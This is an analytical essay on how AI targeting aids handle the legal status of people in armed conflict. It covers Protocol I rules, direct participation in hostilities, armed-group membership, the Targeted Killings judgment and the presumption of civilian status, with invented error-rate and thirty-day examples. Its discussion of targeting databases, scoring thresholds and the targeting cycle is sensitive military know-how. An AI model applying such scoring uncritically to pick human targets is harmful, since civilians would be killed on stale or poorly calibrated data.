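# How AI targeting aids represent changing combatant status and the presumption of civilian status in doubt

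## The rules of attack, targeting software and the meaning of error rates

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, permits attacks on enemy fighters and forbids attacks on civilians. Armed forces now use software that sifts surveillance and intelligence data and suggests people or objects as possible targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Israel's operations in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran among the current cases of such use.

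Before a strike, a commander has to decide whether the law allows an attack on this person now, but the database behind the targeting software usually records whether the person belonged to a group when the entry was last updated. The two questions nearly always have the same answer for a uniformed soldier at the front, but the answers can differ for a fighter who surrendered this morning, or for a bookkeeper employed by an organisation that has both an armed wing and an office.

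### Whom the law protects from attack

Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* sets out the basic rule, the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Article 43 gives them the right to take a direct part in hostilities, so the enemy may not punish them merely for having fought, but it may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep.

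Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who does not fall into the listed categories of armed forces. It protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and it counts a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

Article 41 also protects some fighters. It forbids attacks on people who are out of combat (*hors de combat*): those in the enemy's power, those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. What an attacker should recognise depends on what he can know. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, contrasts an infantryman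 clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look before he fires, with a pilot who can do neither. It argues that the law requires less of the pilot, based on a principle from the war crimes trials after the Second World War that a court should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The same principle ought to require more of a force whose own databases show, for example, that the target has been admitted to hospital.

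These categories best fit wars between states, which lawyers call international armed conflicts. A war between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups, is a non-international armed conflict. Nobody in a non-international conflict has the combatant's legal right to fight, although writers on targeting often use "combatant" loosely for a member of an armed group. The ICRC considers a person a member who can be attacked only if they have a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves fighting. Some states and scholars count more people as members.

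*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* divides the two kinds of war by whether fighters are easy to recognise. It acknowledges that this does not exactly match the legal division, which depends on who the parties are, but the distinction is still useful in practice. Telling a tank from a tractor, or one uniform from another, is a problem of recognising objects. A camera cannot show a man's role in an organisation, so analysts infer it from his calls, movements and contacts, and armed forces have turned to software for that inference.

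### Which treaties bind whom

Protocol I covers international conflicts, and its companion treaty, Protocol II, covers non-international ones. The ICRC (2024) counted 174 states party to Protocol I and 169 to Protocol II in June 2024, and Andorra has since joined both. The important absences are from Protocol I. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the United States signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, as did Iran. Israel is not on the list. Palestine acceded in 2014.

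The Protocol therefore does not bind Israel or the United States as a treaty, but customary law does. Customary law consists of the rules that states follow in general practice because they regard them as legally binding. The ICRC's online casebook locates the rules on the conduct of hostilities mainly in Protocol I and, in parallel, in customary law that applies to both kinds of conflict. Much of the Protocol's content therefore also applies to the two states as custom. American doctrine, for instance, has its own version of the rule on civilians who join the fighting. But a dispute over an Israeli or American strike is partly about which of the Protocol's rules have become custom, and in what form. The presumption of civilian status is one of the contested rules.

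### The targeting cycle

Armed forces do not choose and strike a target in a single decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual of targeting doctrine, divides the work into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, matched legal tests to the phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, traced where AI enters a condensed, four-phase version of the same cycle. Put together, the three give this picture:

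1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance. No particular legal test falls here, and AI support for decisions at this level is still more an aspiration than a practice.
2. Staff develop targets: they research candidates, check them and put them on lists. The test of distinction belongs here. So does software that nominates or ranks people.
3. Analysts match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The law forbids an attack if that expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and it requires attackers to keep the harm as low as feasible. Software can suggest munitions and help with the estimates.
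4. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it.
5. Units plan and carry out the attack, and check their target again. Software can locate and follow a person; Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place.
6. Staff assess what the attack did, sometimes with software that estimates damage, and the results feed the next round.

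A recommendation to target a person usually enters at target development, and under the American manual several steps can follow. Staff open an electronic folder on the candidate and add intelligence until the entry meets the standard for a candidate list. Intelligence agencies can then vet the entry, but this step is optional. The manual reserves it for targets that the commander thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or potential dual use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. A board or similar body must then check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement before the name goes on a target list.

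Days may pass between listing a target and striking it. American air planners usually have at least five tasking orders in hand at once, and the one at the earliest stage looks 72 hours or more ahead. The manual therefore calls for renewed attention during execution to positive identification, meaning identification from observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic signals, and to whether the target is still valid. An operator may be certain that the man in the car is the man on the list and still not know whether he has left the group since the board met. The attacker's verification duty, which is to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is lawful, covers both his identity and whether he is still a valid target. Under the manual, the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

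In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also record that targeting databases once treated only facilities as targets and later came to include individuals. They warn that automatic data feeds can lead to decisions based on "inaccurate or expired information", and give a weather report as an example. An entry about a person's role can also become outdated, and it may be checked less often than the weather.

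### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The manual calls targeting automation "decision support technology". A decision support system gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of these systems: describing (filtering or flagging what is relevant), predicting (forecasting troop movements, for example) and recommending (proposing a course of action or nominating a target). One system may do several of these.

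Targeting software does not have to use AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a written rule, so the same input always yields the same output. Machine learning replaces the written rule with statistical patterns found in large amounts of data. Applied to people, it can flag someone as a possible target because their habits, the places they visit and when they move correlate with those of people already under suspicion. Human Rights Watch includes Israel's Lavender system, about which press accounts and the Israeli military disagree, among the tools that classify persons or objects by inference.

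Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons work only in the execution phase. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support systems matters most when the machine is wrong. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack him unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

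The same system can fall on either side of this line, though. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend as much on how a force configures and commands it as on how engineers built it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, can also narrow the gap by turning the person in charge into a passive approver. Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that a "support" system actually supports anyone's judgment.

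The policy implications are disputed. The ICRC, in a submission to the United Nations, holds that the people who use a system must comply with the law, since the system cannot, and that well-designed decision support may help reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. The two positions overlap, since both depend on whether the people in the targeting chain have the time and information to reject a recommendation, including information about how often the recommendations are wrong.

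### What an error rate measures

Software that ranks people typically gives each person a membership score based on how closely their data resemble those of known members of an armed group. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the system puts forward anyone who scores at or above it as a possible target. The invented figures below describe 100 people, ten of them fighters, with scores from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 70. They assume for now that the law allows an attack on all of the fighters and none of the civilians.

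| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked (score 70 or more) | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not marked (score below 70) | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the group, here 10 per cent. The nine marked civilians are false positives, meaning protected people whom the system marks as lawful targets. The two unmarked fighters are missed cases. Precision is the share of marked people who belong to the group, here 8 out of 17, or 47 per cent.

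An officer with a marked name on the screen needs to know how often marked names are wrong, which for this system is more than half the time. A supplier could truthfully advertise the system as 89 per cent accurate, since it sorts 89 of the 100 people correctly, and add that it marks only one civilian in ten, but neither figure measures the error rate among marked names.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of fighters the system marks (0.8 here) and *f* for the share of civilians it marks (0.1). Then:

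precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If the same system, with the same *r* and *f*, assesses 1,000 invented people of whom ten are fighters, it still finds eight of the ten, but it also marks 99 of the 990 civilians, and precision drops to about 7 per cent. A test result from a population full of fighters is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform across a whole city.

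Moving the threshold changes the balance of errors. Suppose that in the original 100 a threshold of 90 marks five fighters and two civilians. Precision rises to 71 per cent, but the number of missed fighters rises from two to five.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match how often they prove right. A score of 80 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that someone is a fighter only if somebody has checked that about 80 per cent of people with that score are fighters. If the screen showed "80 per cent likely" beside each of the 17 marked names, good calibration would require 13 or 14 of them to be fighters, but only eight are. Showing 47 per cent beside each name would be well calibrated for that group, and might make an officer hesitate.

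The assumption behind the table must also be dropped. Suppose that two of the eight correctly marked fighters have surrendered by the time of the strike. Their scores do not change, because they are based on past calls and contacts. Precision in identifying members is still 8 out of 17, but precision in identifying people whom the law allows an attacker to strike at that moment is 6 out of 17, or 35 per cent.

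## How long a civilian who takes part in fighting may be attacked

Article 51(3) of Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 13(3) of Protocol II sets the same limit for non-international conflicts. A farmer who fires a mortar at a convoy is still a civilian, but the enemy may attack him while he is doing it. He regains his protection at some later point, but the treaties do not define direct participation or specify when that point comes. Lawyers disagree about both, and anyone who builds a database of human targets has to pick an answer, knowingly or not.

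The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worked on the problem from 2003 to 2008 and held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. The experts did not agree on everything, and the ICRC eventually published its own view, Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which is not binding law. *And for Such Time As* (2010), by Bill Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, cites a newspaper report that a dozen experts withdrew their support from the guidance. Boothby is among its most detailed critics, but he still builds his argument around Melzer's categories.

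### Which acts count

Melzer treats an act as direct participation only if it passes three tests together.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely either to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. Military harm need not involve violence. Tapping the high command's telephones or clearing the enemy's mines is enough. The harm need not actually happen, so firing a mortar round that misses still counts. A villager who refuses to act as an informer has not harmed anyone's operations in this sense, whatever his reasons.

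Direct causation requires the harm to follow from the act in one causal step. Modern armies seldom work that way, so Melzer also counts an act that is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated tactical operation that causes the harm directly. In a drone strike, one person may fly the aircraft while another marks the target and a third relays orders. All of them participate directly, although most of them would cause no harm alone. It does not matter whether the operation could have succeeded without a particular person. One of several lookouts at an ambush participates directly even if the others would have sufficed. Cooks and ammunition factory workers participate only indirectly, even though no army can fight without food and ammunition.

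Belligerent nexus means that the act is designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Bank robbers who shoot at police during a war do not meet this test, nor do civilians who use force against soldiers who come to loot their homes. Refugees who clog a road are not taking part in the fighting, even if they badly delay an army, but people who block the road to cover an insurgent retreat are. The test depends on the purpose of the operation and generally not on the person's state of mind, so even a coerced civilian can lose protection. Melzer makes an exception for civilians who are unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know there is a bomb in his vehicle.

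Whether a civilian delivering ammunition may be attacked can depend on how directly the delivery causes harm. In Melzer's view, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port for onward shipping is not. The enemy may still attack the truck in the second case, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack would be excessive.

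The three tests have had a mixed reception. Schmitt's *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) finds serious shortcomings in them as a matter of both law and "military common sense". His *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) argues that the ICRC repeatedly tilts the balance towards humanity and that states will therefore be sceptical. Just Security's *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* (2026), a legal analysis of a recent Israeli campaign, is more favourable. It describes the tests as a generally accurate synthesis of the law and finds that most of the controversy concerns causation.

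The bomb maker is the standard example. Melzer regards assembling an improvised bomb in a workshop as indirect participation and planting it as direct, though the ICRC's experts were divided about the workshop. The United States uses a looser standard, which the bomb maker meets more easily. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, a Naval War College study of invented battlefield situations, writes that the American approach excludes general support such as buying war bonds but includes acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or maintain operations.

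### When an act begins and ends

A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection from attack before the shooting starts. Melzer treats preparing for a specific hostile act, travelling to it and returning from it as parts of the act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts as preparation even if the aircraft will not take off until the next day and nobody has chosen the target yet, but moving bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not.

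The journey out begins when the person physically sets off to carry out a specific operation. The return ends once he has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other activities. Until then he is a fighter withdrawing, and the enemy does not have to treat him as having surrendered. A civilian who attacks a military computer network from home makes no journey, so he may be targeted only during the attack and the preparation that forms an integral part of it.

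Boothby would extend the period at both ends. He argues that participation should last until the return journey is over. He also sees no reason to treat hiding a rifle as the end of participation. A man who cleans and hides his weapon after every engagement so that it is ready for the next one is, in Boothby's view, preparing for combat for as long as the weapon stays hidden. Under that argument alone, many occasional fighters would count as continuous ones.

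It is hard to reconcile with another of Boothby's examples, though. He accepts that someone who builds bombs for unspecified future attacks is only creating a capacity and is not yet participating. The rifleman's next engagement may be just as unspecified. Boothby distinguishes the two men by whether they have combat in mind at the time, which an analyst can seldom observe.

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, also took a broad view. According to Just Security, he would extend the period in which a civilian may be attacked as far "upstream" and "downstream" from the fighting as is reasonably required. This standard gives commanders some flexibility, but it does not specify a number of hours that a designer could build into a database.

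All these accounts need an identifiable human act to mark when the loss of protection begins. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, describe a civilian hacker who gives a team of AI agents a broad goal and leaves them to find and exploit weaknesses. The harm follows a series of decisions by the software, so it does not come in one causal step, and no other people take part whose acts could form a coordinated operation with the hacker's. They conclude that the ICRC tests would class the hacker as an indirect participant, like a weapons manufacturer, so there would be no act of direct participation to which "for such time as" could apply. Melzer counts the use of mines and booby traps as direct participation despite the delay before the harm. Saito and colleagues distinguish these cases because the person who lays a mine has already fixed the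 decisions that the device will carry out.

### Members of armed groups

Melzer regards an organised armed group in a non-international conflict as the armed forces of the non-state side, so its members are not civilians. The enemy may attack them at any time while they remain members, just as it may attack soldiers.

Much then depends on who is a member. Insurgent groups do not consistently use uniforms or identity cards, and a person's tie to the group may come from choice, conscription or clan. Melzer thinks family ties and abstract affiliation are too prone to error and abuse to serve as a test, so he looks at what the person does. Under his test, a member is someone whose continuous combat function involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation.

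A recruit can have this function before his first attack if the group has trained and equipped him to fight for it. Someone who completes the training and then returns to civilian life does not have it unless the group calls him back. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians in Melzer's scheme, even if they work for the group year-round. So do people who only buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations.

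The United States and Israel take a broader view than the ICRC and hold that all members of an organised armed group may be attacked, as Schmitt records in the Naval War College study. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* explains that people who are formally or functionally part of a group share its hostile intent. This approach also treats the two sides equally. A cook in a regular army is a lawful target, so critics of the ICRC test, including the Canadian military lawyer Kenneth Watkin, ask why a cook in an insurgent force should be safe. Defenders of the test answer, according to Just Security, that a state does not have to use soldiers as cooks and accepts the consequences when it does.

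Even the wider approach does not cover everybody on an organisation's payroll. Just Security points out that belonging to Hamas does not in itself make someone a target, because parts of the organisation provide social services. Members can be attacked on the basis of membership only if they belong to its fighting component, which includes the al-Qassam Brigades, or are leaders who control both the fighting and the non-fighting sides. A bookkeeper in a welfare office is therefore protected under either approach. If he joins the armed wing and does the same work there, the American approach allows an attack on him and the ICRC's does not. A record that gives only his occupation and the name of the organisation is not enough to determine whether he may be attacked.

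### The revolving door

The remaining case is the civilian who fights repeatedly without belonging to an armed group, or whose membership nobody can establish. On Melzer's reading, he loses protection from attack during each act and regains it afterwards, a pattern lawyers call the revolving door.

Boothby rejects the idea and cites several other military lawyers in support. Michael Schmitt warns that if civilians can repeatedly opt in and out of the fighting, the soldiers they attack will lose respect for the law, which eventually endangers every civilian. Watkin argues that people who do the same job as combatants should be open to attack under the same rules. Boothby takes the American position from his correspondence with W. Hays Parks, a US government lawyer and long-standing critic of the revolving door. The United States accepts that civilians outside armed groups lose protection only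 for roughly as long as they participate, but it treats repeated participation as evidence that a person is continuously engaged.

Boothby bases his textual argument on the treaty's verb. A civilian loses protection while he "takes part", and a person can take part in a series of events as well as in a single one. Someone who commits an isolated act is protected again when it is over. Someone who keeps returning to the fighting probably spends the intervals checking equipment, refining plans and contacting others, and Boothby finds it artificial to equate him with a neighbour who has stayed out of the war. Against the newer ICRC text, Boothby also cites the organisation's 1987 commentary on the Protocols, which dismissed the idea of "a soldier by night and peaceful citizen by day". The passage supports him less than it appears to, because it concerns a civilian who has been incorporated into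 an armed organisation. Melzer agrees that such a person does not regain protection between attacks through the "revolving door".

Melzer had anticipated many of these objections. He calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. He argues that even repeated participation, whether voluntary or under pressure, does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. His most practical argument is that soldiers could not reliably apply Boothby's rule during operations. They already have trouble telling who is carrying out a hostile act in front of them, and the rule would also require them to establish that a man now doing nothing hostile has fought persistently in the past and intends to do so again. Melzer expects this to lead to mistaken attacks.

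Under the revolving door, the state can still arrest and prosecute the civilian between acts. Its forces can also use force against him under the rules for policing and self-defence, but they cannot attack him as they would attack an enemy soldier.

Boothby and Melzer disagree less than their language suggests. Melzer accepts that repeated participation in support of an armed group can show that a person has a continuous combat function, if the circumstances point to a lasting role, so both men would allow an attack on many of the same people. They disagree about the persistent fighter who has no such role, such as a villager who takes pay from whichever commander is in the area. Boothby thinks the villager's pattern of conduct can itself make him open to attack, while Melzer treats it only as evidence of membership, which an attacker must still establish. The difference matters to designers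 of targeting software because a count of past incidents is easy to store, but a role is much harder to verify.

### The Targeted Killings judgment

Israel's Supreme Court dealt with the same problem on 13 December 2006 in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, usually called the Targeted Killings case. Two human rights organisations had challenged the government's policy of killing people it identified as planning, launching or committing terrorist attacks. The court treated the conflict as international and held that members of Palestinian armed groups were civilians, because the groups did not belong to a state taking part in the conflict. It therefore had no separate category for non-state fighters and had to apply the rule on direct participation to all of them.

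The government argued that customary law allows an attack on a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and does not limit when the attack may happen. As Boothby recounts, the court rejected this and held that all of Article 51(3), including the phrase "for such time as", is customary law and binds Israel.

The court then described two ends of a scale. At one end is a civilian who took part once or sporadically and has since cut his ties to the fighting, entirely or for a lengthy period. The military should not attack him for what he did. At the other end is someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between. He stays open to attack during the rests, which the court regarded as preparation for the next act. The court prescribed a case-by-case assessment for situations between the two, but did not specify how many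 acts make a chain or how many days a short rest can last.

The judgment is stricter about how the military must decide to attack. The military needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. It may not attack a civilian who is taking part in the fighting if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, although the court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers. Expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and an independent investigation must follow the attack. In the English version, published as *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Aharon Barak, with Eliezer Rivlin and Dorit Beinisch concurring, concluded that customary law forbids some targeted killings but not all.

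A current Israeli campaign tests these limits. In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Israeli task force had identified and killed hundreds of people involved in the attack of 7 October 2023. Its targets ranged from Hamas leaders to a man who had driven a tractor through the border fence. According to Israeli media, military lawyers had advised that lethal force must be preventive, so taking part in the attack could not alone justify a strike. A military spokesperson appeared to reject those accounts, saying the policy was to act against all participants, whether or not they belonged to an organisation, through an orderly process that complied with international law. Hamas calls the campaign extrajudicial execution.

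Just Security agrees with the advice attributed to the lawyers. It argues that even on Dinstein's broad view of how long participants may be attacked, having taken part in the attack would no longer be enough to make most of them lawful targets. Many of the strikes may still be lawful because the people killed were current members of an armed group. Having taken part in 2023 is evidence of current membership, but not a substitute for it.

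### How a member leaves

If membership in an armed group leaves a person open to attack at any time, the law needs a way for that membership to end. According to Melzer, it ends when the person stops performing a combat function. He does not have to announce this if his behaviour shows it conclusively, such as by a lasting physical separation from the group and a return to civilian life, or a permanent move to purely political or administrative work. What counts as conclusive varies with the conflict, and if doubt remains, Melzer presumes that the person is protected.

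Others ask for more visible evidence of disengagement. A draft Canadian manual that Boothby quotes requires "affirmative disengagement" that the adversary can objectively recognise, judged on concrete, verifiable facts. The United States takes a similar position and also applies it to persistent participants. American forces regard such a person as a lawful target, whatever he is doing at the moment, until he clearly disengages. Schmitt would accept a long period without participation in place of an affirmative act.

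Schmitt looks to *Al Ginco v. Obama* for how to judge whether a connection has lapsed. In that 2009 American case, the court considered what a detainee's relationship with al-Qaeda and the Taliban had been, what had happened since, and how much time had passed, and found that the relationship had ended. The case was about detention, where a judge has time to hear both sides, while a targeting officer has less time and hears nothing from the person concerned.

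The stricter the demand for visible evidence, the more risk the person leaving has to bear. Boothby accepts this, arguing that people who repeatedly chose to fight should carry the risk that the enemy misunderstands their present status. But someone who deserts an armed group may have to hide it from his former comrades, and this may also hide it from a surveillance drone. Boothby also holds that attackers must take reasonable steps to check that the person is still participating, and may not attack him once they know he has stopped. If they take those steps and still get it wrong, Boothby considers the attack a wrongful act but not a crime, because the mistake rules out criminal intent.

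### One man over thirty days

These positions differ widely on for how many hours the enemy may attack the man in this invented case. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, he twice carries ammunition to an active firing position, on day 3 and on day 17. Each delivery takes six hours, including loading and the journey there and back. At the end of day 20 he visibly leaves the group he has been helping. He hands back the truck, moves to another town and takes a job in a bakery.

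| Reading | Period open to attack | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only specific acts count | The two deliveries | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Repeated participation counts as continuous | Start of day 3 to end of day 20 | 18 × 24 = 432 |
| He had a continuous combat function from day 1 | Start of day 1 to end of day 20 | 20 × 24 = 480 |
| A database flag, set on day 1, never expires | All 30 days | 30 × 24 = 720 |

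Melzer's rule for civilians gives 12 hours, and the view of Boothby and the United States gives 432. Melzer's rule for members gives 480, as does the American membership approach if the man belonged to the armed group from the beginning. None of these lawyers defends 720. The Israeli government came closest when it argued that customary law sets no time limit, but Israel's Supreme Court rejected that argument.

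All three legal readings allow an attack during the 12 hours of the deliveries and forbid one in the 240 hours after the man has left. They disagree about the other 468 hours, when he has not yet left but is not making deliveries. The flag is therefore wrong on every reading for those last ten days, when he is selling bread.

The figure of 432 hours also depends on hindsight. On day 10 a commander knows of only one delivery, and Boothby himself says that a civilian regains protection after an isolated act. Unless there is other evidence that the man intends to continue, nobody can call him a repeated participant until day 17. Based on the information available at the time, he would be open to attack for six hours on day 3 and for the four days from day 17 to day 20, or 102 hours in all. Even this assumes that two deliveries a fortnight apart count as repeated participation, and Boothby gives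 no minimum. It is also unclear whether two weeks would count as a short rest or a lengthy break on the Israeli court's scale.

Which reading applies depends on several facts, including the ammunition's destination. Both the Israeli court and Melzer consider it direct participation to drive ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. If the man had taken it to a distant storehouse for later use, Melzer's count for a civilian would fall from 12 hours to zero. The count would also be zero if the man had honestly believed that the crates held tinned food.

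His role matters most. If a local commander stopped him on the road twice and told him to drive, he is a civilian who took part on two occasions. If the group had trained him, given him the truck and made him responsible for supplying the front, he had a continuous combat function even on days when he didn't drive. The deliveries would look the same from the air in either case. To tell which is true, an analyst would need to know who gave him his orders, whether he was free to refuse, and what he did between day 4 and day 16. If he spent those days loading the truck for the next run, that preparation might count as participation, even on the narrow reading.

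The date he joined also matters. If his continuous combat function began on day 10, he could be attacked for 270 hours in total, made up of 264 hours as a member and the six hours of the delivery on day 3. That total cannot be calculated from a record that he "is a member" if it has no starting date.

If he had slipped away at night and told nobody, instead of leaving openly, he would still have regained his protection on Melzer's account when he gave up his role for good, although a court would judge the attacker on the information reasonably available. On the American account, he would remain a lawful target until he did something the other side could verify. If an informant reported on day 22 that he was working in the bakery, the attacker would have to look into the report before striking. An attack on day 25 by a unit that had received the report but never opened it would be hard to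 defend on any of the three readings.

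## What the law requires when a person's status is in doubt

Three provisions of Protocol I set out an attacker's duties toward a person whose status is unclear, and the first duty is to check. The unit that never opened the report about the bakery had not checked what its own side knew, so it had a problem before any question of doubt arose.

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. If they are still unsure whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian" under Article 50(1). Article 52(3) similarly protects objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

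### What an attacker has to verify

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds four steps of verification in the treaty's wording, its drafting history and military practice, though the treaty does not list them. The attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, uses it to decide the person's legal category, and confirms that the person about to be struck is the one the information describes. Suppose an informant reports that a certain man belongs to a rocket crew. Asking how the informant knows is part of the second step. Deciding that a rocket crew member is a lawful target is the third, and recognising the man when he leaves his house is the fourth. A mistake at any step can kill a civilian, even if the other three are done correctly.

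Verification concerns the particular person, not a category that person fits. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this argument in 2009 and examined who the victims of specific incidents were. On this reasoning, a profile that fits many fighters may give analysts a reason to look at someone, but they still have to verify that person's status.

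"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. One draft of the rule would have required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military. The diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 rejected this as unrealistic and instead required attackers to do everything feasible to check, so a commander who does this and is still mistaken has not breached the rule. In deciding what is feasible, commanders may consider the danger to their scouts and the other demands on their drones. A soldier under fire may have no feasible way to check further. Staff who put a name on a list three days before a strike usually have more options, so they must do more.

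The duty also lasts until the attack. Sari cites the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, under which putting someone on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty. The intelligence must still be current when the attack happens, and under the Norwegian manual, observers who lose sight of the person must identify them again.

### How much doubt is too much

Read literally, Article 50(1) seems to forbid an attack whenever there is any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts state practice, in which armed forces have always attacked some targets without being certain. The drafters did not say how much doubt rules out an attack. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British one that would have lifted the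 presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act.

The drafters also replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, and scholars disagree about whether this matters. Three participants in the conference, Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, wrote in their commentary that the two words mean the same here. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters wanted a rule less formal than a courtroom presumption, one that soldiers could understand and apply quickly. On their reading, the rule applies only when the indications are mixed. This does not make it easier to lawfully attack someone about whom the attacker knows nothing, because the attacker has not verified that the person is a lawful target.

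The strictest standard comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols, which requires planners to call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Critics answer that slight doubt almost never goes away in a war against insurgents. But the passage is about when to look again, so this objection is weaker than it would be if slight doubt forbade the attack. One can hold that slight doubt calls for another check, where feasible, and that only more serious doubt rules out the attack.

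The Yugoslavia tribunal, a criminal court, addressed the question in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether it was "reasonable to believe" that the person attacked was a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and the information he had. An appeals chamber used nearly the same test for objects in the Karadžić case in 2019. This reasonable-attacker standard protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, but sincerity alone does not excuse him. For example, an officer may honestly trust a software recommendation that a reasonable officer, aware of how often the software was wrong, would have questioned.

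The judges in *Galić* required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but a criminal court resolves doubt in favor of the accused. An acquittal therefore does not prove that the attacker gave the victim the protection the article requires.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available to him from all sources. It also declared that the rule does not override his duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Its later military manual repeats both points, and France made a similar reservation about troops and the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss point out that,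 with these additions, the amount of doubt allowed depends partly on military factors. Protecting troops can justify a quick decision when a car fails to stop at a checkpoint. That justification is much weaker when the target is asleep at home and the aircraft overhead can wait, though a commander could still invoke "the military situation" by arguing that the man will be gone by morning.

Other states word the standard differently. Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", which sounds stricter. An expert manual restating the law of air and missile warfare sets no specific level. It treats doubt as sufficient if it would cause a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances to hold back. This test is sensible but gives little help to an officer deciding whether to attack.

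The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law contains no separate rule on doubt. Its commentary calls for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack" and warns against automatically attacking anyone who "might appear dubious". Melzer's later guidance for the ICRC ties the standard to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve. The factors he lists include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. His approach and the British one both take danger to troops into account, so they are closer than the 1987 remark about slight doubt would suggest.

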